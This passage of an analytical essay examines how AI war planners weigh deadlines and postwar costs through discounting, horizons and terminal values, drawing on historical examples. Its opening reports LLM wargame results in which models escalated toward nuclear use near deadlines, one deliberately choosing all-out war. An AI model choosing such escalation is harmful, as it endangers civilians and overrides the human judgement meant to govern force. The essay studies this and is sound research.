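It is hard to say how much of the change the deadline caused, because Payne never ran the same scenario with and without one. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. Two of the four deadline scenarios pushed the models toward nuclear weapons in other ways. In one, an enemy strike was imminent and success required "decisive nuclear action". In the other, the enemy meant to overthrow the models' government and "all options must be considered".

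The other two scenarios, a race for mineral deposits and a standoff over a disputed territory, provide cleaner evidence. GPT-5.2 won all four of its games in them, with peaks between 450 and 950, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended games. But in the standoff, one side was told in the prompt that it was weaker in conventional forces and had to rely on nuclear deterrence, so the race for minerals is the best test of a deadline alone. GPT-5.2's peaks there ranged from 450 to 725, though it played that scenario against other models only twice.

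The deadline doesn't always explain the timing either. Half of the deadline games ended more than two turns early. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, once on turn 5 of a 15-turn game whose scenario warned of an imminent attack. That warning explains the early escalation better than a calculation about the last turn does.

GPT-5.2 didn't choose all-out war in either case. Payne's simulation included accidents, which had a 5% to 15% chance of raising a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 chose levels 950 and 725, and accidents raised both to 1000. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2's choices were still extreme, but counting these two outcomes as decisions to destroy cities would overstate what it did.

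Payne presents the findings as patterns without much statistical certainty because they come from only 21 games. Newer models have replaced all three that took part, and their behavior may differ in either direction. Affonso found that cooperation rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash, while in OpenAI's smallest models it fell from 50% to 1.5% over a few generations. To learn how its planner handles deadlines, a staff has to test the version it uses, ideally in the same scenario with and without an end date.

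### The last hours of two wars

Human commanders have also kept attacking when they knew a war was about to end. Delegates signed the armistice of 11 November 1918 shortly after 5 a.m., and it took effect at 11 a.m. Fighting continued through the morning. The historian Joseph Persico put that day's casualties on all sides at 10,944, including 2,738 deaths.

These figures show that many commanders carried on when waiting a few hours would have spared their men. Others halted their attacks, so the deadline alone didn't determine what a commander would do. The figures don't show that the fighting intensified, because roughly 9 million soldiers died in about 1,570 days of war, an average of nearly 6,000 a day on all fronts.

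William Wright was one of the commanders who kept fighting. His American 89th Division attacked the French town of Stenay that morning and suffered about 300 casualties. Wright later explained that the division needed the town's bathing facilities. This was a poor reason to attack, but it concerned the period after the ceasefire. Armies usually keep the positions they hold when a ceasefire begins, so a planner that takes the aftermath into account can still have a motive to seize ground at the last minute.

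Other explanations don't involve a last chance to gain ground. Some units learned of the armistice late. John Pershing, the American commander, told Congress that the army had been following orders from Ferdinand Foch, the Allied supreme commander, to keep up the pressure on the Germans. Foch gave those orders on 9 November, when nobody could be sure Germany would sign.

The 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah in Lebanon is a clearer example of a late surge. The UN Security Council called for an end to the fighting on 11 August, and the ceasefire began on the morning of 14 August. Jan Egeland, then the UN's humanitarian chief, said that 90% of Israel's cluster-munition strikes had taken place in the last 72 hours of the war, when everyone could see a ceasefire was coming.

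Cluster munitions scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, and some fail to explode on impact. Hundreds of thousands of unexploded bomblets remained in southern Lebanon's fields and villages, where they continued to kill and injure people. Most of this harm came after combat ended, like the blackout in the power-station example.

The 90% figure is a UN estimate, and the timing doesn't prove a motive. Israel greatly expanded its ground offensive in the same three days, and its troops needed covering fire. Hezbollah was also still launching many rockets. An Israeli military inquiry concluded in 2007 that the army had fired most of the munitions at open areas from which Hezbollah operated, and that their use was lawful. But the approaching ceasefire may have influenced when Israel launched the offensive itself.

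Neither case shows what the same commanders would have done without a known deadline. This is also the main gap in Payne's experiment, but a simulation can be rerun without the deadline.

### Hiding or randomizing the end

If a known last day encourages betrayal, one remedy is to keep the date secret or leave it to chance. In theory, this works when the chance of another day is high enough and there is no latest possible date. People in Dal Bó's experiment cooperated more when the end was uncertain, and so did Teo's largest model.

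The designer of a military planner, however, can usually hide the date only from the planner. An enemy that still knows the date can attack on the last day while the planner spares the enemy's power stations. In the two-army example, the planner loses only 1 point (it gets 0 instead of 1), but the enemy gains 4. The planner's loss in a real war could be much larger if one day's attack can decide the outcome.

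Leaving out the date can also make a planner erratic. Yao and colleagues found that agents that weren't told the number of rounds seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, and that this depended heavily on the model used. An explicit probability that the war will continue may work better than no information, since the planner can then at least compare the value of keeping a truce with the value of breaking it. The probability also has to be believable, because a planner that reads news of progress in peace talks may lower its estimate of $\delta$ below one half before anyone announces a date.

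Governments often can't keep the date of a ceasefire secret. Both armies have to stop at the same time, because the first to stop risks being attacked and the last will seem to have broken the agreement. Orders have to reach scattered units, which is one reason the 1918 armistice took effect six hours after it was signed. Civilians, aid agencies and monitors need to know when they can move safely. And when the Security Council votes on a ceasefire resolution, the public learns that an end is near.

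A truly random end to the war would also cause harm, because making it credible would require both sides to be willing to keep fighting on days when they could have stopped. A shorter gap between agreement and ceasefire would leave less time for last attacks without prolonging the war, as long as the orders still arrived in time.

Negotiators can also reduce what a last attack gains. If they set the ceasefire line where the armies stood at the signing, ground taken between then and the ceasefire is worth much less. A game designer can do something similar. In Payne's race for minerals, the side with more territory on turn 15 won everything. If the designer instead picked the scoring turn at random from all 15 after the game, territory seized on the last turn would matter only one time in fifteen. This wouldn't help if a side could still win by knockout.

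None of these measures gives the aftermath itself any weight in a planner's objective. In the earlier power-station example, the penalty for the full year of blackout was 73 points. If scoring has only a 90% chance of continuing each day, the expected number of blackout days counted is nine, and the expected penalty is 1.8 points.

A penalty that reliably follows the ceasefire would be a stronger deterrent. If an army later lost more than 2 points for each day it had shelled power stations, for example through sanctions or a war-crimes trial, sparing them would be the better choice on every day, including the last, whatever the enemy did. But the penalty would deter a planner only if its objective counts points after day 10.

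## How discounting shrinks postwar costs

An objective can include every reward after a ceasefire and still give distant ones almost no weight. The infinite return multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that weight falls to 37% after 100 steps and to 0.004% after 1,000. Readers can easily miss this because the formula has no last step and so seems to cover the whole aftermath.

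### Effective horizons

Researchers often summarize a discount factor by its effective horizon, which is the sum of all the weights:

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$ the sum is 100. An endless cost of 1 point per step therefore has the same total as 100 steps without discounting. The half-life is the number of steps after which a cost has lost half its weight:

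$$k_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \gamma}$$

At 0.99 it is 69 steps.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon of 100 steps still carry 37% of the total weight, but those after step 458 carry only 1%, however long they continue. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, rely on this when they train simulated robots. Because "distant rewards contribute negligibly", they stop each simulation once the remaining weight is too small to matter. This saves computing time and is harmless when training a robot arm. In a war simulation with daily steps, the same rule could justify stopping after 15 months.

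Discounting can also represent a risk that the task will end. Suppose a planner doesn't discount, but after every step there is a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the task ends and nothing later counts. Step $k$ then takes place with probability $\gamma^k$, so the expected total equals the discounted total. A planner with a discount factor of 0.99 per day ranks plans as if every day, in war or in peace, had a 1% chance of being the last.

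A time limit used in training can accidentally add to this effect. Pardo and colleagues point out that a planner that can't observe the time remaining learns as if the episode could end at random. If it stays in one state for a whole episode of $T$ steps, the chance of ending appears to be $1/T$ per step. The planner therefore learns, in effect, with a lower discount factor than the designer chose.

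Tests on small problems show that a planner can become short-sighted abruptly as its discount factor falls. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that only maximizes reward with one that also values reducing its own uncertainty. Two of the tasks, Bandit and Diagnosis, require several observations before the planner knows enough to act well. With a factor of 0.9, the two planners behaved identically, because the benefit of further observations came too late to affect their choices. With 0.99, the second planner succeeded more often, by 22 percentage points on Bandit and 7 on Diagnosis. It also succeeded more often without discounting. Most of the change occurred between 0.95 and 0.99. A military planner with too low a factor could similarly attack a city without first surveying its water system.

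### The length of a step

A discount factor applies once per step, so its effect over time depends on how long a step lasts. If a simulator advances one second at a time, a factor of 0.99 halves the weight of a cost every 69 seconds. The table compares longer steps and some annual discount rates. An annual rate $r$ corresponds to a yearly factor of $1/(1+r)$.

| Discounting | Effective horizon | Weight after 1 year | Weight after 10 years |
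|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 per day | 100 days | 2.6% | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 per month | 8.3 years | 89% | 30% |
| 7% a year | 15 years | 93% | 51% |
| 3% a year | 34 years | 97% | 74% |
| 2% a year | 51 years | 98% | 82% |

If an engineer changes a simulator from monthly to daily steps and leaves $\gamma$ at 0.99, the effective horizon falls from more than eight years to 100 days. To keep the old horizon, the engineer would have to raise $\gamma$ to $0.99^{1/30}$, or about 0.9997. The change looks like a technical refinement, and a reviewer comparing the two settings files would see the same $\gamma$ in both.

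It can also change which plan wins. In the earlier example of a shorter war with a worse aftermath, plan A is cheaper by 7 points a month in months 5 to 7, while plan B is still fighting. Plan B is then cheaper by 2 points a month for 57 months, until plan A's aftermath ends three months before plan B's. With a monthly factor $\gamma$, plan B has the lower total if

$$2\left(\gamma^3 + \dots + \gamma^{59}\right) - \left(\gamma^{60} + \gamma^{61} + \gamma^{62}\right) > 7\left(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2\right)$$

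This holds when $\gamma$ is above about 0.92. A factor of 0.99 per month is well above the threshold, but 0.99 per day amounts to about 0.74 over a 30-day month:

| Discounting | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 130 | B |
| 0.99 per month | 170 | 110 | B |
| 0.99 per day | 30 | 34 | A |

Plan A's aftermath adds 180 points to its cost without discounting, but only 3.5 points in the last row.

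### Why engineers discount anyway

The textbook reason for discounting is to keep an endless sum finite. Without it, a cost of 1 point a day forever and a cost of 3 points a day forever both add up to infinity, so a planner can't tell them apart. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 100 and 300. But Pardo and colleagues note that engineers commonly discount even in tasks of fixed length, where the sum is already finite.

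AI designers discount future rewards partly because it makes learning easier. An estimate of value far into the future accumulates random variation from every step along the way. In Pardo and colleagues' robot tasks, PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, often failed badly with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) when it wasn't given the time remaining. It was much more stable with that information, so the incomplete state description caused some of the trouble.

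An algorithm can still fail when the horizon is long. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports that TD3, an algorithm for continuous control, failed on a fixed-length task when the effective horizon exceeded 100 steps. The paper proposes learning a substitute reward that helps a planner with a short horizon score well on the true total reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest at which TD3 worked, the substitute raised the average score from about 3,200 to 3,400. The substitute became harder to learn as the discount factor fell, which limits its use when the planner's horizon is much shorter than the real one. A simpler remedy for a campaign planner might be to decide monthly instead of daily, since 100 steps would then cover about eight years.

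The best argument for discounting concerns errors in the planner's model of the world. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that a planner with an inaccurate model can get better real results from a lower discount factor than the one used to judge those results. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *POMRL* (2022) both build on this result. If $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ is the factor used for judging, $\gamma$ the lower one used for planning, and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, the planner ignores rewards worth at most

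$$R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

This loss shrinks as $\gamma$ rises toward $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. A second loss, from mistakes in the model, grows with $\gamma$ because a longer horizon gives the planner more wrong predictions to act on. The best $\gamma$ is usually an intermediate value, and it rises as the model learns from more data.

The argument for discounting applies fairly strongly to war planning, because planners have poor models of what follows a war. A program that searches thousands of plans is likely to find one whose aftermath looks mild only because the model is wrong. Giving the aftermath less weight makes such a plan less attractive.

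Using a low discount factor to handle uncertainty amounts to forecasting that distant costs will be nearly zero, which is usually a bad forecast. Suppose a staff can't tell whether a destroyed power grid will cost 1 point a month or 5. If both are equally likely, the expected cost is 3, and a planner that counts it as 0 is further from that than one that picks either figure. Discounting also shrinks every cost at the same rate, including costs that are easy to predict, such as pensions for wounded soldiers.

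### Whether later harm matters less

None of these engineering reasons implies that a death in ten years is less bad than a death today. But if an engineer sets $\gamma$ to 0.99 because training fails at 0.999, the planner will accept more deaths later to prevent fewer deaths now, as if someone had made that moral judgment.

Pure time preference means giving a benefit or harm less weight only because it comes later. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether it is justified. Frank Ramsey, a British mathematician and economist, called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928, since the date of an experience doesn't change what it is like for the person who has it. Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, later defended some time preference. He argued that without it, the present generation might have to make extreme sacrifices for the many generations to come, and that morality doesn't demand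 this of anyone.

Arrow's argument is weaker for the aftermath of a war. Most of the people who would live through plan A's five-year aftermath are already alive, and sparing them requires three more months of fighting, not sacrifices without end. (Those months also cost lives, but the objective can count these directly.)

People who reject pure time preference can still discount money. If a government invests 82 dollars today at 2% above inflation, in ten years it can pay a bill of 100 dollars in today's prices. Future people may also be richer, so an extra dollar would help them less. Neither reason easily justifies discounting the harm to a child who has no clean water in the second year after a ceasefire.

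### Official discount rates

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the US president's budget, sets discount rates for federal agencies in Circular A-94. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, by OMB director Vought (2025), replaced the 2023 version with the 1992 one. *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (OMB, 1992) prescribes a base rate of 7% a year after inflation for public investments, which was roughly what private investments earned before tax.

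Lower rates apply to cost-effectiveness analysis, which looks for the cheapest way to get a given result. OMB notes that comparisons of defense systems often fall into this category. These analyses use the government's own borrowing rates, which OMB updates every year. *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) lists inflation-adjusted rates of 1.1% for three years, 1.6% for ten and 2.0% for 20 or 30.

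A separate circular, A-4, covers regulations. Its 2023 version set a default discount rate of 2%, but OMB rescinded it in 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025) recounts. Agencies must again calculate costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%, according to OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*.

A discount factor of 0.99 per day is equivalent to an annual discount rate of about 3,800%. Anyone who proposed that rate for a bridge or a fighter jet would have to justify it, but in a planning program it can be a default setting that nobody has to justify.

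OMB wrote Circular A-94 for budget decisions, not for comparing campaign plans. A contractor who followed its rules to compare them would discount all future costs, including those with no monetary price. The contractor would also base the main total on costs and benefits to US citizens and report effects abroad separately. A year of blackout in an enemy country would therefore appear in the analysis but not in the main total, whatever the discount rate.

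### The cost of veterans' care

Caring for veterans is a real cost that these rates shrink. Bilmes (2021) estimated in *The Long-Term Costs of United States Care for Veterans* that the United States would spend $2.2 to $2.5 trillion by 2050 on veterans of the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and related theaters. Most of this was still unpaid in 2021, the year American troops left Afghanistan. More than 40% of these veterans were already entitled to disability payments for life, and Bilmes expected the share to reach 54% within 30 years.

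Suppose a planner had weighed the lower estimate at the start of 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. For simplicity, assume that the $2.2 trillion is in constant dollars and that the government pays it in equal daily amounts until the end of 2050:

| Discounting | Weight at the start of 2003 | Share of the full cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.2 trillion | 100% |
| 2% a year | $1.42 trillion | 65% |
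| 7% a year | $0.65 trillion | 30% |
| 0.99 per day | $12.5 billion | 0.6% |

The true weights would be lower because Bilmes expects spending to peak decades after the wars, as veterans age. A dollar paid at the end of 2050 is worth 39 cents in 2003 at a 2% discount rate and 4 cents at 7%.

Discounting at 7% instead of 2% cuts the bill by more than half, but a planner would have to take it seriously at either rate. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, almost five decades of care count about as much as a few days of combat. For comparison, the Pentagon put the cost of the first three to five days of the 2026 war with Iran at $11.3 billion, which Bilmes called too low in an interview with Harvard Kennedy School (2026).

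Short wars can also have lasting costs. The 1991 Gulf War lasted about six weeks, and 37% of its American veterans receive disability benefits for life, according to the same interview. Bilmes expects the war with Iran to follow this pattern. If a third of the roughly 55,000 troops deployed there claim benefits, the cost could run to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These costs depend only partly on how commanders fight. They also depend on how many troops are sent and on laws such as the PACT Act, which gives veterans exposed to toxic substances a right to compensation and care.

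Government accountants discount these payments at a rate far below 7%. U.S. Treasury's *Note 13. Federal Employee and Veteran Benefits Payable* (2026) values compensation and burial benefits for veterans of all eras at $7.3 trillion as of September 2025. It uses a discount rate of 3.1% but also assumes that benefits rise by 2.4% a year, which offsets most of the discounting. After both adjustments, a payment 30 years away keeps about 82% of its weight, compared with 13% at a rate of 7% after inflation.

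The same accounts show how a discounted cost grows as payment approaches. During the 2025 fiscal year, the government paid $187 billion in these benefits, but interest added $211 billion to the liability because the remaining payments were a year closer. Bilmes has proposed a trust fund to set money aside for these benefits. The financial case for discounting is stronger if such a fund exists, because it assumes that a smaller sum today can grow to cover the bill.

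### Average reward

Some designers avoid discounting by maximizing the average reward per step over an unlimited future:

$$\bar{R} = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

(When outcomes are uncertain, the planner uses the expected value.) *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) traces this criterion to work by Ronald Howard in 1960. It suits a task that continues indefinitely in much the same way, such as running a factory line, where a bad first week hardly matters.

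An objective that averages costs over an unlimited horizon would give no weight to almost everything of interest in war planning. A ten-year occupation that costs 3 points a month adds up to 360 points. Averaged over a century, that is 0.3 points a month; over 10,000 years it is 0.003, and in the limit it is zero. Any cost that eventually stops has the same average as no cost at all, so plans A and B tie, and both tie with a plan that blacks out the country for a hundred years. An objective with no discounting and no end date can therefore leave out the aftermath as completely as one that stops at the ceasefire.

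### Undiscounted sums and Blackwell optimality

Adding up all costs at full weight gives the right answer for plans A and B because both aftermaths end, but it fails if a war leaves a permanent cost. If one plan costs 1 point a month forever and another costs 3, both totals are infinite and the planner can't rank them. The designer can restore a ranking by stopping the sum after, say, 50 years. This brings back a fixed horizon, but one that covers most of the aftermath that the people who fought the war will live through.

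David Blackwell, an American statistician, proposed a criterion that handles both cases. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best policy for every discount factor above some threshold:

$$\text{best for all } \gamma \text{ with } \gamma_{\text{bw}} < \gamma < 1$$

If A and B are the only plans available, plan B is Blackwell optimal, and the threshold is the monthly discount factor of about 0.92 calculated earlier. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that such a threshold exists for any problem with finitely many states and actions. A designer who knew the threshold could run an ordinary discounting algorithm with a factor above it and be sure of getting a Blackwell-optimal policy.

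Blackwell optimality ranks policies by their long-run average first and uses temporary costs to separate those that tie, as *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that a policy with the best average need not be Blackwell optimal, because it may incur needless costs before it reaches its long-run behavior. A Blackwell-optimal planner would avoid a ten-year occupation that brought no lasting gain.

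Blackwell's criterion would favor the same occupation for a tiny permanent gain, though. If the occupation also saved 0.01 points a month in border defense, from the start and forever, the savings would take 36,000 months, or 3,000 years, to make up for the 360 points. The criterion would still favor the occupation because it compares long-run averages first. Few governments would want a planner to reason this way, since the border may not exist in 3,000 years.

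The example also shows why the threshold can be hard to use. A planner would choose the occupation only with a monthly discount factor above about 0.99997, far beyond the range where TD3 could learn. As the 2020 paper on average-adjusted rewards points out, the limited precision of computer arithmetic prevents any program from reaching Blackwell optimality in every problem.

### Discount rates that fall over time

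One could also discount the near future at a higher rate than the distant future, so that costs decades away keep some weight. Uncertainty about the right rate is a reasonable justification for this. Suppose 1% and 7% a year are equally likely to be correct. Averaging the weights that these two rates give a cost is equivalent to using a single rate of 3.5% for a cost ten years away, but 1.7% for a cost a century away, because by then the 7% rate contributes almost nothing to the average.

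The difficulty is that a planner with falling rates can abandon its own plans. Suppose a cost $k$ months away has a weight of $1/(1+k)$. Bombing a power station in July would save 10 points at once and cost 15 points a month later. The planner compares these amounts in January and again in July:

| Date of the calculation | Weighted saving | Weighted cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10/7 = 1.4 | 15/8 = 1.9 | Spare it |
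| July | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 | Bomb it |

The only change between the two dates is that July has arrived. With a constant factor of 0.9 per month, the later cost is always worth 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 points at the time of the bombing, so the planner spares the station in both calculations. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that, when weights depend only on the delay, only constant-rate discounting rules out such reversals.

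A designer can prevent these reversals by setting each calendar month's weight when the campaign begins and never recalculating it. July and August then keep their weights of 1/7 and 1/8, and the plan still spares the power station. But planning software usually runs again as new information arrives. If each run counts months from zero, the July run will recommend the bombing that commanders ruled out when they approved the January plan.

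## Valuing the situation that combat leaves behind

An objective that stops at the ceasefire gives every aftermath a value of zero. Engineers have four standard ways to replace that zero. They can count more steps, learn a value for the state at the cutoff, write a price or a requirement into the objective, or keep the simulation running until the situation settles. These remedies work in robotics, economics and chess. Whether they or any other safeguard would work in war planning depends on four questions:

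- Does it need experience or a model of what follows combat?
- Does it need many outcomes to learn from?
- Does it still work when an adversary acts against it?
- Who sets its numbers?

A simulated robot can fall thousands of times in training, and each fall takes seconds to observe. The aftermath of a war unfolds over years, happens once, and has disputed causes. An enemy may also study the planner and adapt to it. If nobody can measure the value of that aftermath, the planner's choice may depend on the preferences of whoever set the number.

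### Longer and rolling horizons

The simplest remedy is to keep scoring after the ceasefire. In the earlier example, plan A brings a short war with a severe aftermath, and plan B a longer war with a milder one. The planner switches from A to B if scoring runs at least to the end of month 18. A designer who doesn't know that threshold in advance needs a rule for when a horizon is long enough.

One rule limits the error from everything left out. If no step can cost more than $r_{\max}$, the costs more than $n$ steps ahead add up to at most

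$$\frac{\gamma^{n}\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

This is the bound behind Kernbach and colleagues' rule for stopping a simulation. To keep the error below a tolerance $\tau$, the designer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln\left(\tau(1-\gamma)/r_{\max}\right)}{\ln \gamma}$$

With a maximum cost of 3 points a month, a monthly discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 10 points, the horizon has to be 339 months, or about 28 years. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) uses a similar formula, which multiplies the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ by a logarithm. With a discount factor of 0.999, the horizon in this example rises to 475 years. Without discounting, the bound gives no finite horizon.

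The bound is much longer than 18 months because it assumes that the worst monthly cost continues forever. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) proves that a designer can't improve on it without knowing something about what happens after the cutoff. In the proof's example, a plan makes the best choice in every round up to the cutoff and the worst choice in every round after it, and loses exactly as much as the bound allows. A staff confident that neither aftermath will last more than 60 months can cover both in full by counting 67 months.

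Even with a rolling horizon, the first forecast has to extend far enough ahead. A planner that always looks 12 months ahead picks plan A on the first day, and has already destroyed the power grid by the time its forecast reaches month 18.

A longer horizon also relies on a longer forecast, which can make decisions worse. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated highway in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*. When the truck planned one step ahead and ignored everything later, it crashed in 86% of 100 episodes. Adding a forecast of the next 10 steps, based on a simple driving rule, cut this to 39%, while a 20-step forecast cut it to 43%. When the truck planned two to five steps ahead, it crashed in 0% to 2% of episodes with the 10-step forecast and 2% to 4% with the 20-step forecast. The other vehicles changed lanes,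 which the driving rule didn't predict, and the error grew with the length of the forecast. The truck never crashed when it planned two steps ahead with no forecast, so a small extension can be enough if the danger appears quickly.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. A model that put plan A's aftermath at 1.4 points a month instead of 3 would be exploitable, because it would wrongly rank A above B, with a total penalty of 124 for A and 130 for B. The paper proves that when a planner can choose any policy, including policies that change over time, its model either ranks all policies correctly, treats them all as equal, or reverses at least one pair. It also derives a safe horizon within which a planner can avoid a relaxed form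 of the problem. In war planning, a horizon short enough for the model to stay reliable may be too short to include most of the aftermath.

A longer horizon is still the most direct remedy for a staff that has a usable model of the postwar years. Someone has to build that model and set the monthly penalties, and there are few past wars to check it against. An enemy could also exploit a fixed cutoff. If scoring stops at month 18, the planner is not penalized for a truce that lets the enemy rearm until month 19.

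### Bootstrapping at time limits

A planner can learn about a long future from short episodes if it adds its own estimate of the last state's value whenever a time limit ends an episode. Pardo and colleagues trained the one-legged Hopper robot this way in episodes of 200 to 300 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. When its objective stopped at step 300, the same robot learned to dive forward at the end.

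They also built a task in which a ball has to push a cube to a target, which then moves. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, a planner trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than one trained without it. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) repeated the comparison on walking robots with a different learning algorithm and also found significant improvements, especially for robots that often reached the time limit.

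The method works because states like those at the cutoff also occur in the middle of episodes. A robot in mid-hop at step 300 looks much like a robot in mid-hop at step 100, and the program has data on what follows step 100. Pardo and colleagues note that the program's predictions have to be reliable, and recommend varied starting states so that short episodes cover enough situations. An experiment by Reda and colleagues shows how much this coverage can matter. A two-legged robot that always started training in nearly the same pose scored about 2,460 from that pose, but 199 when its joints started anywhere up to halfway to their limits. A robot trained on that wider range scored about 1,790 in the same test.

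A combat simulator that stops at the last shot provides no experience of peace. An engineer can relabel the ceasefire as a truncation, and the software will then look up the value of the first day of peace, but no training episode has continued from that day. If the program keeps its values in a table that starts at zero, the entry stays at zero and the new label changes nothing. A neural network would extrapolate from the most similar states in its training, which might be quiet days in the middle of the war, so its estimate would not be based on what happens after the war.

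If the simulator did include the postwar years, bootstrapping would make them easier to learn. Pardo and colleagues point out that a program can end an episode as soon as it reaches a well-known state and use the value it has already learned for that state. Separate episodes could then cover the last month of fighting, the first winter after the ceasefire and the third year of reconstruction, so no single run would have to last five years. But training would still need far more episodes than the historical record contains, so nearly all of them would have to be simulated. The learned value would then reflect how the simulated enemy behaves after a ceasefire, which may differ from how a real enemy behaves.

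### Terminal costs and constraints

Engineers who control chemical plants and robots often use model predictive control. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first step, measures the result and plans again. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, writes the cost of a plan with $N$ steps as

$$J_N = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_j, u_j) + F(x_N), \qquad x_N \in X_0$$

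The running cost $\ell$ depends on the state $x_j$ and the action $u_j$ at each step. The terminal cost $F$ applies to the last state, so it is a terminal value with the sign reversed. The terminal constraint $X_0$ is the set of states in which a plan may end.

A good terminal cost can make up for a very short horizon. Hamze and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated traffic to estimate all the costs beyond a truck's planning horizon. With this estimate as the terminal cost, a truck that planned one step ahead had no crashes, whereas it crashed in 86% of episodes without the estimate. But the network needed millions of training steps, and no comparable training is available for war.

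A poor terminal cost can steer a controller toward bad endings. Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), in *Constrained model predictive control*, were probably the first to set out systematically what a terminal cost and constraint need for a stable system, according to Grüne. From every state $x$ in $X_0$, some action $u$ must lead to a next state $x'$ that is also in $X_0$ and satisfies

$$F(x) \ge \ell(x,u) + F(x')$$

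The terminal cost $F$ of a state must therefore be at least the cost of the next step plus the terminal cost of the state that follows. Applying this condition month after month shows that $F$ must be at least the sum of all remaining costs. For plan A's aftermath, a terminal cost of 3 points for each remaining month meets the condition, but a total of 100 for all 60 months is too low. A terminal cost of zero is acceptable only if the last state incurs no cost and can stay that way, which rules out a ceasefire in a country without electricity.

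Grüne also explains when a controller can do without any terminal cost or constraint. Suppose that from every state, the lowest achievable total cost is at most $M$ times the lowest possible cost of the next step. Grüne's formula then guarantees stability with a horizon of 3 steps if $M$ is 2, 23 steps if $M$ is 10, and 460 steps if $M$ is 100. A deceptive ceasefire is therefore the hardest case. Fighters hiding in the hills cost almost nothing today and a great deal later, so $M$ is enormous. (These results also assume that the model is accurate.)

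A terminal constraint is useful in war planning because nobody has to decide how many days of fighting a day of blackout is worth. A staff could require that, at the ceasefire, every hospital has power and a police force exists. Plan A would fail this test, so the planner would choose plan B. The rule that the system must be able to stay in $X_0$ resembles NATO's idea of a "self-regulating" end state. The rule would exclude a power grid that works on the day of the ceasefire but has fuel for only a week.

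An adversary makes such a rule hard to satisfy. Hamze and colleagues could not guarantee a safe terminal set even on a highway, because other drivers, though not hostile, may come close to the truck at any time. An enemy could blow up its own power stations and make the requirement impossible to meet, leaving the program no permitted way to end the war. A terminal cost avoids this problem by penalizing a bad ending without forbidding it.

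Economic planners often use a simpler terminal value called a salvage value, a price for each asset left after the last period. In the earlier economic model, a machine bought in year 17 returns 1 unit less than it costs, so any salvage value above 1 unit makes the purchase worthwhile.

A war planner could similarly earn points for each power station still working at the ceasefire. In the earlier example with four stations, bombing the first saves 10 points in combat and bombing the second saves only 5. Any salvage value between 5 and 10 points per station leads the planner to bomb only the first, which is the right decision. The points have to depend on whether a station supplies anyone, or the planner could collect them for intact stations whose power lines it has destroyed.

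An expert can supply a terminal cost, constraint or salvage value directly, without a simulator of peace or thousands of outcomes. These methods are therefore easier to use in war planning than bootstrapping, but their results depend heavily on the expert's judgment.

### Quiescence search

A chess program that stops its search in the middle of an exchange can badly misjudge the position. If the last move it considers is a queen taking a defended pawn, it counts an extra pawn, although the opponent is about to take the queen. Claude Shannon proposed in 1950 that programs should evaluate only relatively quiet positions. A quiescence search does this by continuing past the depth limit wherever captures remain, usually looking only at those captures, and counting the pieces once the exchanges are over. This reduces the horizon effect but doesn't remove it, as the case of the trapped bishop showed.

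A war simulation can likewise replace its fixed ending with a test of stability. In the earlier example, where three quiet days ended the episode, scattering the enemy's fighters in 20 days scored −23 and disarming them in 40 scored −43. Suppose the simulation may instead stop only when no armed force remains at large. If the planner scatters the fighters, the simulation keeps running until they return two months later and fight for another 60 days. If that fighting defeats them, the plan scores −143, so the planner disarms them in the first place. Under this test, unlike a longer waiting period, the episode can't end while the threat remains, so the planner gains nothing by delaying the fighters' return.

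A useful test also has to cover slower dangers. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the equivalent requirement for robots. A program can safely stop looking ahead only if the robot has reached a region where it can maintain its current level of safety. If a later violation is unavoidable, a program that stops early will rate the robot's state as safer than it is. After a war, the test would be whether the people in charge can keep the power on, pay the police and feed the population with the resources they will have.

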